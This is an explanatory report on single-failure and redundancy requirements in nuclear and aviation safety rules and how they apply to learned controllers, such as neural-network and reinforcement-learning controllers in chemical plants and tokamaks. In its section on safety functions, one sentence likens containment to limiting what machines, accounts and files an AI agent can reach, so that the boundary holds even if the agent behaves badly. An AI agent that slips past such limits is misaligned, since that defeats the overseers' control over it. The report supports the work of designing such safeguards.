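# Single-failure and redundancy requirements for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

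## Controllers, protective systems and kinds of failure

A single-failure requirement is a safety rule that a vital function, such as stopping a nuclear reactor, must still work after any one part breaks. The nuclear industry calls its version the single-failure criterion, and makers of aircraft, cars and process plants follow similar rules. Designers usually meet such a rule by installing more sensors, pumps or valves than the job needs, so that losing one still leaves enough. These rules were developed for machinery whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Some plants now use controllers that learned their behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator, and it is much less clear how a rule about broken parts applies to them.

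### What a controller does

A controller keeps a plant where its operators want it. It reads sensors, works out what to change, sends commands to valves, motors or heaters, and then starts over, anywhere from a few times an hour to thousands of times a second. The workhorse of industry is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. It takes the error e, meaning the gap between the target and the measured value, and computes a command u:

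u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The command depends on the current error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer who knows the three constants can calculate the command for any history of errors by hand.

In an imaginary plant, a steel vessel holds toxic liquid that operators want at 150 °C. An electric heater warms the liquid, and three sensors measure its temperature. A neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers (its weights), sets the heater's power once a second. A trip, a simple dedicated circuit, cuts the heater's power and closes two isolation valves on the outlet pipe when the sensors show 180 °C. The valves are in series, so either one can hold in the contents alone. The liquid makes no heat of its own and cools once the power is off. In the basic version, the network and the trip read the same three sensors.

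### How engineers make a learned controller

The network in this plant is a learned controller, which means it computes control actions with a function derived from data or from trial and error. There are two main ways to develop such a controller.

One way to set the network's weights is to fit them to examples. Suppose a skilled operator ran the heater by hand for a year, and the plant logged each temperature and the power setting she chose. Engineers can adjust the weights until the network's output for each logged temperature is close to her setting. The network then imitates her within the range of conditions in the log. The log has no examples outside that range, but the network will still output a power setting there.

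The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and a reward signal scores the results. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) sets out the standard formal version. At each step t the controller observes a state s_t and picks an action a_t. The plant then moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward r_t. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of

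G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number above zero and no greater than one, sets how much later rewards count. For the heater, the reward might be the squared gap between the temperature and 150 °C with a minus sign in front, less a small charge for electricity. If designers leave something out of both the reward and the situations that come up in training, it has no influence on the weights. A sensor that sticks at 150 °C while the liquid boils could easily be one of those things.

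Controllers are normally trained in a simulator, because trial and error on a real vessel of toxic liquid would be dangerous. Sometimes the simulator is itself learned. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes a project on the Booster, a particle accelerator whose physics is hard to simulate accurately. The team fitted a neural network to the accelerator's operating data and used it as the simulator. They put the trained controller on a fast chip, but tested it on a bench and not in the working control loop.

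### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A learned controller has operated valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for years. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and conventional automation had not worked on one of its columns. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa and the plant's owner (then JSR, now ENEOS Materials) built a simulator of the plant and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning. Judging by its name, their algorithm is a kernel method rather than a neural network, but it also learns by trial and error.

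The engineers first checked the controller's choices against past operating data and live readings. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing. By 2026, according to Control Global, it had run for more than four years, and the owner estimated that it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

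These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The comparison with manual control also calls for some caution, because experimenters on a working plant cannot choose the state it starts from, which makes one run hard to compare with another. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) makes this point in examining another real deployment, where the learned controller ran stably. Four years of routine production is still serious evidence that a learned controller can do the everyday job, but it is much weaker evidence about faults. Neither Yokogawa's 2022 account nor Control Global's describes a trial in which someone deliberately disabled a sensor or jammed a valve while the controller was operating.

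### Running a plant and stopping it

A domestic hot-water tank has a thermostat, which switches the heating element on and off all day. It usually also has a separate thermal cut-out, which may go unused for years but disconnects the element if the water gets dangerously hot. The thermostat is a controller, and the cut-out is a protective system, meaning equipment that detects a dangerous condition and brings the plant to a safe state, separate from the equipment that runs it. In the example plant, the network is the controller, and the sensors, trip and valves form the protective system.

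Nuclear usage is similar but divides the hardware further. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary, IAEA (2022), a "protection system" runs from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act, and those devices belong to a "safety actuation system". In this report, "protective system" covers both. Authorities also differ on whether safety equipment may do operational work. The *Glossary of terms* that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for the draft 2026 edition of its assessment principles reserves "safety system" for equipment with no operational function. The IAEA allows some components of a safety system to do ordinary work in some plant states and safety work in others. ONR would classify a controller that runs the process continuously and also contributes to safety as only "safety-related".

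The Yokkaichi project deliberately kept the controller separate from the protective systems. Fixed rules limited what the controller could command, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation. Engineers call an automatic version of that last step runtime assurance. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," the owner's production technology manager told Control Global. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa's later project at a Saudi gas plant also relies on the existing plant's safety functions.

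Fusion experiments also give learned controllers considerable authority. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained to command all the magnetic coils that shape the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine. At DIII-D, an American tokamak, a learned controller fully determines the actuator commands every 50 milliseconds, but *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) notes that hard-coded machine safety limits bound those commands. Such limits are useful, but they are not full protective systems. If a fixed rule caps the example plant's heater at 5 kilowatts, the cap holds whatever the network does, but it does not depend on the temperature, and a steady 5 kilowatts may be enough to overheat the vessel in an hour.

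### What the protection is for

A safety function is a specific purpose that people or equipment must achieve to prevent harm. Several devices may serve the same function. The IAEA reduces the list for a nuclear power plant to controlling the chain reaction, cooling the radioactive material and confining it. The example plant needs only two safety functions.

Its shutdown function is to stop the heating and keep it stopped. A trip that cuts the power but restores it as soon as the reading drops below 180 °C has not performed this function. Stopping the heating is harder in a nuclear reactor because the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction ends, which is why the IAEA lists cooling as a separate function.

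The containment function is to keep the toxic liquid inside the vessel and its pipes. (The IAEA normally calls the function "confinement" and the structure that performs it "containment", but most people outside the field use one word for both.) For software, containment means limits on reach and access. For an AI agent working on a computer network, the boundary is the set of machines it can connect to and the accounts and files it can open. In both cases, the boundary must hold even when the thing inside behaves badly.

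### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in an item, or some other departure from the way it should work. A failure is the loss of the item's ability to do its job. Corrosion on a smoke alarm's battery contact is a fault, and when the corrosion breaks the circuit, the alarm has failed, even if there is no fire. The IAEA counts an item as failed once it becomes incapable of functioning, whether or not it is needed at the time. This matters for protective systems because they are on standby most of the time.

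A random failure comes from wear, damage or chance and affects one item at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, software or training, and recurs whenever its trigger recurs. For example, if the author of a calendar program forgot leap years, every copy goes wrong on 29 February, and replacing one copy with another does not help. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on safety at work, makes the same distinction between wear that occurs randomly in time and mistakes in specifying and designing a system. In the example plant, a broken sensor wire is a random failure. If an engineer mistakenly set the trip to 280 °C instead of 180 °C, the trip will fail systematically, every time the liquid rises above 180 °C but stays below 280 °C.

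Equipment is fail-safe if loss of power, signal or a part leads to the safe state. Heavy lorries have brakes of this type, in which air pressure holds the brakes off against a spring, and the spring applies them if the air leaks away. In the example plant, the heater switch needs current to stay closed, so a dead trip circuit turns the heater off, and springs shut the isolation valves if their air supply fails. Fail-safe equipment occasionally causes an unnecessary stop. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, which reproduces the definitions in the international standards, describes a "safe failure" partly in terms of the safety function operating spuriously. Fail-safe design covers only the failures its designers thought of. If the switch contacts weld together, for example, the heater stays on. A neural network has no natural equivalent of the spring, since a network that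 freezes may leave its last power setting in force.

### Redundancy and voting

Redundancy means having more ways to perform a function than the function needs, such as a second isolation valve. Engineers describe redundant protection in terms of channels, each a complete path from sensor through decision to output. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* notes that channels may be identical or differ in design.

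A system with several channels needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Under k-out-of-n voting, the system acts when at least k of its n channels signal the need for action. The example plant's trip uses 2-out-of-3 voting, so it acts when at least two of its three temperature readings indicate that a trip is needed.

The choice of k trades missed overheating against false trips. Suppose each sensor independently has a probability p = 0.01 of reading too low when the vessel overheats, and the same probability of reading too high when nothing is wrong. A 2-out-of-3 trip misses overheating only if at least two sensors read too low, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.0003.

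| Sensors that must call for a trip | Chance of missing real overheating | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 3 | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With 2-out-of-3 voting, the trip still works correctly if any one sensor sticks high or low. The small numbers in the table apply only if the sensors fail independently, and not if a shared cause produces a common-cause failure, such as when a technician miscalibrates all three on the same afternoon.

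### The question

Can engineers show that the shutdown and containment functions survive any single fault when the plant has a learned controller? This question can be read in two ways, depending on which component is credited, meaning relied on in the safety argument to perform the safety function.

On the plant reading, the plant must stay safe when the learned controller fails. If the network commands full power at 179 °C, for whatever reason, the safety argument relies only on the trip and the valves. Engineers don't have to prove that the network behaves well, but they must show that the trip and valves will work whatever it does, and that no single fault can disable both the protection and the controller. The shared sensors in the example plant are an obvious place to look for such a fault. Yokkaichi falls under this reading.

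On the component reading, the learned component itself must keep performing a safety function when something fails. Suppose designers replace the trip's simple comparison with a network that decides when to cut the power. The network must still cut the power in time if a sensor sticks or a memory chip corrupts one of the weights. Because the safety argument relies on the network, the evidence has to be about the network. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* reports a simulation that gives some idea of what such evidence looks like. Controllers had to correct an accelerator beam using 16 magnets, one of which was stuck at a random setting. A conventional controller (a PID without the derivative term) failed in every test episode, while one of the learned controllers succeeded in a third of them. That is a real engineering improvement, and it suggests that learning can produce some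 tolerance of faults. But the task was beam quality, not safety, and a single-failure requirement would be met only if the controller succeeded with any one of the 16 magnets stuck, at any setting the fault could leave it in.

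## The single-failure criterion in nuclear safety

The US Atomic Energy Commission, then the country's nuclear power regulator, drew up the single-failure requirement in the mid-1960s to protect important safety functions against random failures. It applied the requirement first to the plant protection system and later to emergency core cooling, according to *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006). Regulators in Britain, Finland, Japan, Korea, Russia and China now have their own requirements or guidelines, which *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015) reviews for Canada's nuclear regulator.

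### The texts

In the United States, the criterion is part of Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, the General Design Criteria that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses in licensing reactors. The appendix defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. Under the same definition, "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." Active components must act, for example by starting, moving or switching, while passive components, such as pipes, only have to stay intact. A fluid or electric system meets the criterion if it can still perform its safety functions after any one active component fails, assuming the passive components work, and after any one passive component fails, assuming the active components work.

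The IAEA has a similar rule in SSR-2/1, its design requirements for nuclear plants, and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has one in its "reference levels" for existing reactors. *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2016) quotes both.

| Text | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| US Criterion 21 | No single failure may disable the protection function. Taking a component or channel out of service must leave the required minimum redundancy, unless the designer can show acceptable reliability in another way. |
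| US Criterion 22 | Natural events, maintenance, testing and accident conditions must not disable the function through their effects on redundant channels. Designers must use diversity as far as is practical. |
| US Criterion 23 | After disconnection, loss of power or air, or exposure to conditions such as fire, the protection system must end up in a safe state or another acceptable one. |
| US Criterion 24 | The failure of a control component, or of a part that control and protection share, must leave a protection system that still meets all its requirements. |
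| IAEA Requirement 25 | Every safety group must meet the criterion. Designers must count spurious action as a failure, and must allow for passive failures unless they can justify leaving them out. |
| WENRA E8.2 | The analysis of design-basis events must assume the worst single failure, with its consequences, at the worst time and in the worst plant configuration. |
| WENRA E10.7 | The protection system must meet the same two conditions as in US Criterion 21, without the exception. |

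A design-basis event is a mishap the plant must withstand, such as a broken coolant pipe. A safety group is the set of equipment that performs all the actions needed after one such event.

Engineers use IEEE 379, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, for electrical and electronic equipment. IEEE (2001) interprets the criterion and sets out an acceptable method of analysis. IEEE (2014) replaced that edition with one that states requirements, and a separate guide followed in 2024. Another standard, *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems*, covers pumps, pipes and valves.

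### What counts as one failure

The criterion is stricter than "any one part may break", mainly because of what engineers must add to the one failure.

Under the single-failure criterion, a single failure includes any further failures it causes. If a pump's motor catches fire and the fire burns through the cable of the pump beside it, that counts as one failure, and the design has to cope with losing both pumps. This is why nuclear plants put redundant equipment in separate rooms and run its cables along separate routes.

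Nie and colleagues also assume that any undetectable failure, meaning one that sets off no alarm and that the specified tests cannot reveal, is always present. They add the single failure to these hidden failures and to any failures that caused the event or followed from it. In their example, a turbine trips during an accident, disturbs the electricity grid and so cuts off the plant's normal power supply. The safety systems must work without that supply and with one further failure.

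Spurious action counts as a failure because equipment can do harm by acting as well as by not acting. A valve that opens by itself can drain a cooling circuit just as a burst pipe can.

The rules are less strict for passive components. The IAEA and WENRA both let designers leave out a passive failure if they can show that it is very unlikely and that the event would not affect the component. In the Canadian design, the analysts assumed only active failures for roughly the first 24 hours after an event, and active or passive failures after that. The passive failures they considered in fluid systems were worn seals and leaking cracks in pipes that run at moderate pressure and temperature, because they judged other kinds too improbable in combination with an accident. They did not distinguish between active and passive failures in electrical equipment, so they assumed that a wire, like a diesel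 generator, could fail at any time. Appendix A says that the NRC has not finished working out when designers must consider passive failures in fluid systems.

These exemptions make the criterion less absolute than it sounds. Engineers often call it deterministic, meaning that the designer assumes a failure regardless of its probability. But someone must first decide which failures are credible enough to assume, and Nie and colleagues base that decision on reliability analysis, operating experience, engineering judgement or a mixture of them. Probability therefore still affects which failures the designer has to consider.

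### Which equipment must comply

Appendix A applies the criterion well beyond the protection system. The systems that remove residual heat from the core, cool it in an emergency, cool the containment building and clean its air must all work despite a single failure, whether they have only on-site power or only grid power. The batteries and on-site power network must also work despite a single failure.

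Ordinary control equipment does not have to meet the single-failure criterion. Criterion 13, which covers instrumentation and control in general, has no such condition. Instead, Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after "any single malfunction" of the systems that control the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. This matches the plant reading of the question about learned controllers. A learned controller that is not credited with a safety function does not have to meet the single-failure criterion, but the protection system must handle its possible malfunctions.

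### Carrying out the analysis

Nie and colleagues describe the procedure for a new reactor, and it begins with the events and not with the hardware. For each design-basis event, the analysts:

1. list the safety functions that the event calls for, such as shutdown, core cooling and isolating the containment;
2. find the actions that can achieve each function, such as inserting the control rods or closing a valve;
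3. identify the smallest sets of equipment that can carry out those actions;
4. go through each set, assume that a component fails, and trace the effects, in what engineers call a failure mode and effects analysis;
5. check that at least two of the sets have no common equipment or common weak point, including power sources, relays and cooling water.

If two sets are truly independent, a failure inside one cannot affect the other, so the analysts don't need to trace failures between them. Most of the work is establishing that independence. For each event, the analysts then pick the most damaging single failure, called the limiting single failure, and include it when they calculate how the accident would unfold.

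### The example plant

In the last section, the example plant's trip looked sound because it would still work if any one of its three temperature sensors stuck. A single-failure analysis must also cover the rest of the equipment. Suppose the designers chose the cheapest wiring, with one power supply for all three sensors and one voting circuit that compares their readings with 180 °C. When at least two readings reach that temperature, the circuit cuts the current that keeps the heater switch closed and opens a vent that releases the air from both isolation valves, so that their springs shut them.

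In this event, the neural network continuously commands full heater power. The protective system must stop the heating and contain the toxic liquid. The table covers one fault at a time.

| Fault | What happens as the vessel overheats | Heating stops? | Liquid stays in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor sticks at 150 °C | The other two readings trigger the trip | Yes | Yes |
| One sensor wire breaks | The circuit counts the lost signal as a call to trip, so one more is enough | Yes | Yes |
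| The sensors' power supply dies | All three signals disappear and the trip acts at once | Yes | Yes |
| The sensors' power supply sags | All three sensors read far too low | **No** | **No** |
| The voting circuit sticks at "no trip" | The correct readings have no effect | **No** | **No** |
| The heater switch welds shut | The valves close but the heater stays on | **No** | **In doubt** |
| One isolation valve jams open | The other valve closes | Yes | Yes |
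| The shared air vent blocks | Both valves stay open | Yes | **No** |
| The outlet pipe cracks before the first valve | Liquid leaks out above the closed valves | Yes | **No** |

The two rows about the power supply show how fail-safe design can give false confidence. A dead supply is harmless because the designers planned for it, but a supply that delivers the wrong voltage is worse because the sensors still send plausible readings. 2-out-of-3 voting gives no protection against this fault because all three sensors share the same supply.

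The welded switch shows why a failure's consequences count. Besides causing the shutdown function to fail, it may cause the vessel to burst, because the heater keeps heating liquid trapped by the closed valves.

To remove these weak points, the designers could give each sensor its own power supply and build two voting circuits. Each circuit would get all three readings, open its own heater switch and vent its own isolation valve. With the two switches in series, either one can cut the power. The cracked pipe is a passive failure, so the designers could make the pipe very strong and argue that a crack is too unlikely to consider. Alternatively, they could bolt the first valve directly to the vessel, leaving almost no pipe to crack.

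The improved design can still fail the criterion if its two switches are only tested together. Suppose technicians test the trip every month by checking that the heater goes off. Either switch can turn it off, so the test would pass even if the other had welded shut a year ago. Analysts must assume that such an undetectable failure has already happened, which leaves only one working switch, so the design fails the criterion. Testing each switch separately solves this problem. Criterion 21 similarly requires that channels can be tested independently, so that operators can find lost redundancy. The two isolation valves also need separate tests.

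### Sensors shared with the network

So far the network has made errors while all the sensors worked. But in the basic version of the plant, it reads the same three sensors as the trip, so a sensor fault can cause its errors.

Suppose sensor A sticks at 140 °C and the network responds by turning up the heat. Sensors B and C correctly read 180 °C, so the trip works. But sensor A's fault caused the event, so the analysts must still add a single failure. If they assume that sensor B also sticks low, only C signals a trip. The 2-out-of-3 voting requires two signals, so the trip fails and the vessel overheats.

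Criterion 24 addresses this situation. When a part that control and protection share fails, the remaining protection must still meet every requirement, including surviving a single failure. Two sensors that must agree do not meet the single-failure requirement. The designers could add a fourth sensor and use 2-out-of-4 voting, so that C and D would still trip the heater after A and B had failed. Or they could give the network its own sensor, which leaves all three for the trip.

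The argument does not depend on how the network makes decisions, so it works the same way for a PID controller. But the analysts must know everything the network can affect. If it could change the 180 °C setting in the voting circuits, for instance, one bad command could both cause the overheating and disable the trip. Criterion 24 requires designers to limit connections between control and protection so that these connections do not significantly impair safety.

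### Maintenance and N+2

Equipment removed for maintenance cannot perform its safety function, so maintenance reduces redundancy just as a failure does. Suppose the example plant has separate sensors for the network, and a technician removes one of the trip's three sensors for calibration. If the voting circuits ignore the missing channel, the trip needs both remaining sensors and can no longer tolerate a failure. If the technician sets that channel to "trip", a high reading from either remaining sensor is enough, so the trip still works if one of them fails. However, a single false high reading will then stop the plant.

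That solution works for signals but not for pumps, because a dismantled pump cannot run. If a function needs N units, an N+1 design has one extra and can tolerate one failure. An N+2 design can tolerate one failure while another unit is under repair.

| Pumps installed | Number needed | Number left with one in repair and one failed | Function survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, each able to do the whole job (N+1) | 1 | 0 | No |
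| 3, each able to do half the job (N+1) | 2 | 1 | No |
| 3, each able to do the whole job (N+2) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, each able to do half the job (N+2) | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Bašić and Vrbanić report that some countries require N+2 for certain safety functions so that safety systems stay reliable during repairs while the plant keeps running. In an N+1 plant, operators have limited time for such repairs. An older IAEA guide, which Bašić and Vrbanić call outdated but which the agency had not replaced when they wrote, lets operators go without single-failure protection during a relatively short repair. If operators cannot restore or replace the component within the time set by the plant's operating rules, they must shut the plant down or put it in another safe state.

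The choice is partly financial, since an N+2 plant costs more to build but its owner can carry out a long repair without reducing power. Under the guide, operators should also keep repair times reasonably short even when the criterion is still met. This is sensible because an N+2 system with one pump under repair has only N+1 redundancy.

### Design errors that every channel shares

In a single-failure analysis, engineers take the design as given and work out what happens when one part of it fails. The analysis would therefore normally miss a systematic error, such as a trip temperature of 280 °C that an engineer mistakenly specified for every voting circuit.

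NRC has not read Appendix A as treating specification errors as single failures, although the appendix counts several failures from one occurrence as one failure, and a mistake in a specification might be such an occurrence. The introduction to Appendix A lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which suitable requirements have yet to be defined. Designers must still consider these failures, but the appendix does not specify what would be enough. Criterion 22 calls for diversity only where practical, but Criterion 26 requires two independent systems, based on different principles, for controlling the chain reaction.

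The 2000 edition of IEEE 379 makes a similar distinction. Analysts treat certain common-cause failures as single failures, such as several channels failing when their shared power supply fails. They do not have to assume failures from design deficiencies or manufacturing errors, which the standard leaves to quality assurance and equipment qualification (tests that equipment works in the conditions it will face). NRC covers hidden defects shared by digital channels in a separate document, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity to Address Common-Cause Failure* (2024).

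European regulators use the same division to classify accidents. WENRA's scheme for new reactors has one level for single initiating events, where the analysis includes a single failure and the design relies mainly on redundancy. Another level covers events with multiple failures, such as losing all the emergency generators of one type. At this level, according to Bašić and Vrbanić, the emphasis moves to diversity, and designers may use more realistic calculations if they can justify them.

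This gap matters a great deal on the component reading, where a learned component is itself part of the protection. Suppose the designers replaced the comparison with 180 °C by three copies of a trained network on three separate computers. The design could pass a conventional single-failure analysis, since two computers would still work if one broke. But training errors are systematic, so if the network wrongly classifies some pattern of temperatures as safe, all three copies will do the same, and the analysis would not reveal it.

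### The dispute over its worth

Some critics object that the criterion takes too little account of how often things happen. Bašić and Vrbanić offer a rule of thumb that a set of equipment with a motor-driven pump fails about once in 100 demands, and one with a turbine-driven pump about once in 10. If an accident has a frequency of once in 10,000 years, the accident together with one such failure has a frequency of

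1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 years

for the motor-driven pump, or 1 in 100,000 years for the turbine-driven one. The criterion requires the plant to cope with both combinations. Now take a disturbance that happens about once a year, in a plant with two motor-driven pumps that fail independently. The chance that both fail gives

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 years.

That combination is 100 times as frequent as the first one, but it includes two failures, so the criterion does not cover it.

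The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel that advises NRC, assessed the criterion in a 2005 letter, *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*. It credited the criterion with making engineers search systematically for weaknesses, which had generally produced robust designs, but wrote that redundancy alone might not deal with common-cause failures, several independent failures, lost support systems, damage to neighbouring equipment or repeated human errors. NRC had already added rules to compensate, including one for station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power) and another for disturbances in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it also required plants to improve the availability of their auxiliary water supply.

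The committee drew evidence from NRC's computer models of plant risk. The staff varied the redundancy of different systems and calculated how often the core would be damaged. The effect varied by a factor of about 100 from one system to another. Reducing redundancy made core damage far more frequent for some systems and led to almost no change for others.

This is good evidence that equal redundancy does not provide equal safety, but weaker evidence for removing the redundancy that seemed to have little effect. The measure was core damage, and the systems that cool the containment or clean its air do much of their work after the core is damaged. Weakening them could have almost no effect on the modeled results and still let more radioactive material escape. The results also depend on how well the models represent failures with shared causes, which are the hardest to estimate.

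NRC's staff had proposed three alternatives, besides continuing to change the rule case by case. The first would use the estimated frequency of each accident sequence to choose which failures designers must assume. The second would relax redundancy requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. The third, and most ambitious, would set numerical reliability targets for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity against frequent events and less against rare ones. ACRS agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose, and pointed out that nobody had yet defined what would count as violating a reliability target. The finished paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*, came out in August 2005 as SECY-05-0138.

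### Part 53

In a 2006 notice, the NRC said that it was considering a complete set of risk-based requirements for any type of reactor, to be called Part 53, and that the Commission had told the staff to include the search for an alternative to the single-failure criterion. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 as an alternative to the older licensing rules, and it does not require the criterion.

The title of Part 53 describes it as "risk-informed" and "technology-inclusive", and the case for leaving the criterion out rests mainly on these two ideas. A committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, made that case in a 2010 report that Bašić and Vrbanić summarise. In a probabilistic risk assessment, any component can fail, alone or with others, and analysts estimate how likely each combination is. The committee argued that assuming exactly one failure defeats the purpose of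 such an analysis. It said designers could still use single failures to find out which components matter most, but regulators should not require this. It added that risk assessment deals with uncertainty openly, whereas traditional analysis covers it with safety margins of unknown size. Technology-inclusiveness matters because the Atomic Energy Commission wrote the General Design Criteria for water-cooled reactors, and they do not always suit other types.

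One advantage of the criterion is that it can be applied without data on failure rates. An engineer can see that the example plant has only one heater switch without knowing how often such switches weld shut. A probabilistic assessment needs an estimate of that rate, and its result is only as good as the estimate. New designs have little operating history on which to base one. Estimating the failure rate of a learned component in a protective system would be particularly hard, because the rate depends on how often the component meets situations that its training did not prepare it for.

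The criterion is also easier to enforce than a reliability target. If a reviewer can point to a specific part whose failure disables the shutdown function, the designer has to change the design. With a reliability target, the two sides can argue at length over whether the true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Canada has kept the criterion even for small reactors, requiring each safety group to work despite any single component failure in the worst equipment configuration that the operating rules permit.

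A regulator could require both approaches. The risk assessment would show where two failures are more likely than the criterion implies, and the criterion would set a minimum that does not depend on estimates. That minimum seems worth having for equipment whose failure rate is not reliably known.

### The proposal of July 2026

Part 50 still contains the criterion, but NRC has proposed making it easier to depart from. An executive order of May 2025 required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of that revision. An applicant who does not want to follow one of the General Design Criteria may now need a formal exemption. Under the proposal, the applicant would instead justify the deviation in the licence application.

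NRC's summary of the proposal mentions no change to the definition of a single failure. The only criterion it singles out for rewriting is Criterion 28, where applicants could propose a different accident in place of the ejection or dropping of a control rod. But the permission to deviate applies to the General Design Criteria as a whole, presumably including Criteria 21 to 24, so the definition could apply to fewer designs even if its wording stays the same.

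In a letter of 24 July 2026, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, ACRS describes the proposal's draft guidance, which sorts events by frequency. Design-basis events would be those that start at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and designers would analyse them with the traditional conservative methods. For rarer events, down to once in a million reactor-years, designers could use realistic assumptions and take credit for equipment outside the safety systems if the event does not affect it. A learned controller outside the safety systems might then be credited in some rare accidents without meeting the standards for safety equipment, which would make its behaviour part of the safety argument.

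ACRS generally supported the proposal but stressed that designs would still need sufficient safety margins and adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. It also warned that removing detailed requirements could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities. Under the draft guidance, a plant that complies with Part 50 automatically counts as having enough defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating history shaped the rules, but doubted it for advanced reactors, which have little operating experience and build control and protection into integrated systems. It suggested that those designs would need a separate assessment.

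The NRC gave the public 45 days from publication to comment on the proposal. The definition of a single failure was still in Appendix A on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Designers who license a reactor under Part 50 therefore still start from the criterion. They would also start from it under the proposal, but could more easily argue that their design should not have to meet it.

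## Single-fault rules in aircraft, cars and process plants

Aircraft, process plants, cars and factory machines all have single-fault rules, but none is quite the same as the nuclear criterion. Some allow one fault to defeat a safety function if the fault is rare enough or the harm is limited. They also define "one fault" differently.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a rule called 14 CFR 25.1309 to airliner systems. The current text, from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule sets a limit for each "failure condition" according to how much harm it would do. The approximate figures below come from the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

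| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit in the rule | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less |

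If 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A catastrophic condition with a probability exactly at the limit would then have about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

Catastrophic conditions must also not result from a single failure. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. They can leave out a failure only if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen, and the FAA does not let them use probabilities to argue this. The guidance makes a limited exception for some equipment that protects against outside conditions, such as a cargo hold's fire protection. This equipment may have no backup if the probability of losing it to a single failure is within the limit for a major condition.

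The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Bombardier, a Canadian aircraft maker, wanted to limit the definition to one occurrence affecting one component. The FAA refused because it wants applicants to count failures of several parts from a common cause as one failure. The applicant therefore has to show that redundant channels are independent, and the guidance lists a sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause.

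The 2024 rule also deals with hidden failures, which nobody detects when they happen. Suppose losing both a main system and its backup would be catastrophic, and the backup can fail unnoticed. The designer must first show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The probability that the backup has already failed must then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the main system's failure must be remote. If the backup fails once in a million hours and technicians check it every 1,000 hours, it just meets the first limit. If the main system also fails once in a million hours, the combined probability per flight hour is

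1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1 billion.

This is more lenient than the nuclear practice of assuming that an undetectable failure is already present.

Under FAA guidance, a software error, meaning a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Applicants must still consider whether one error could affect several channels. They can look for errors in simple systems by testing every case, but complex systems often have too many possible states to test or even list.

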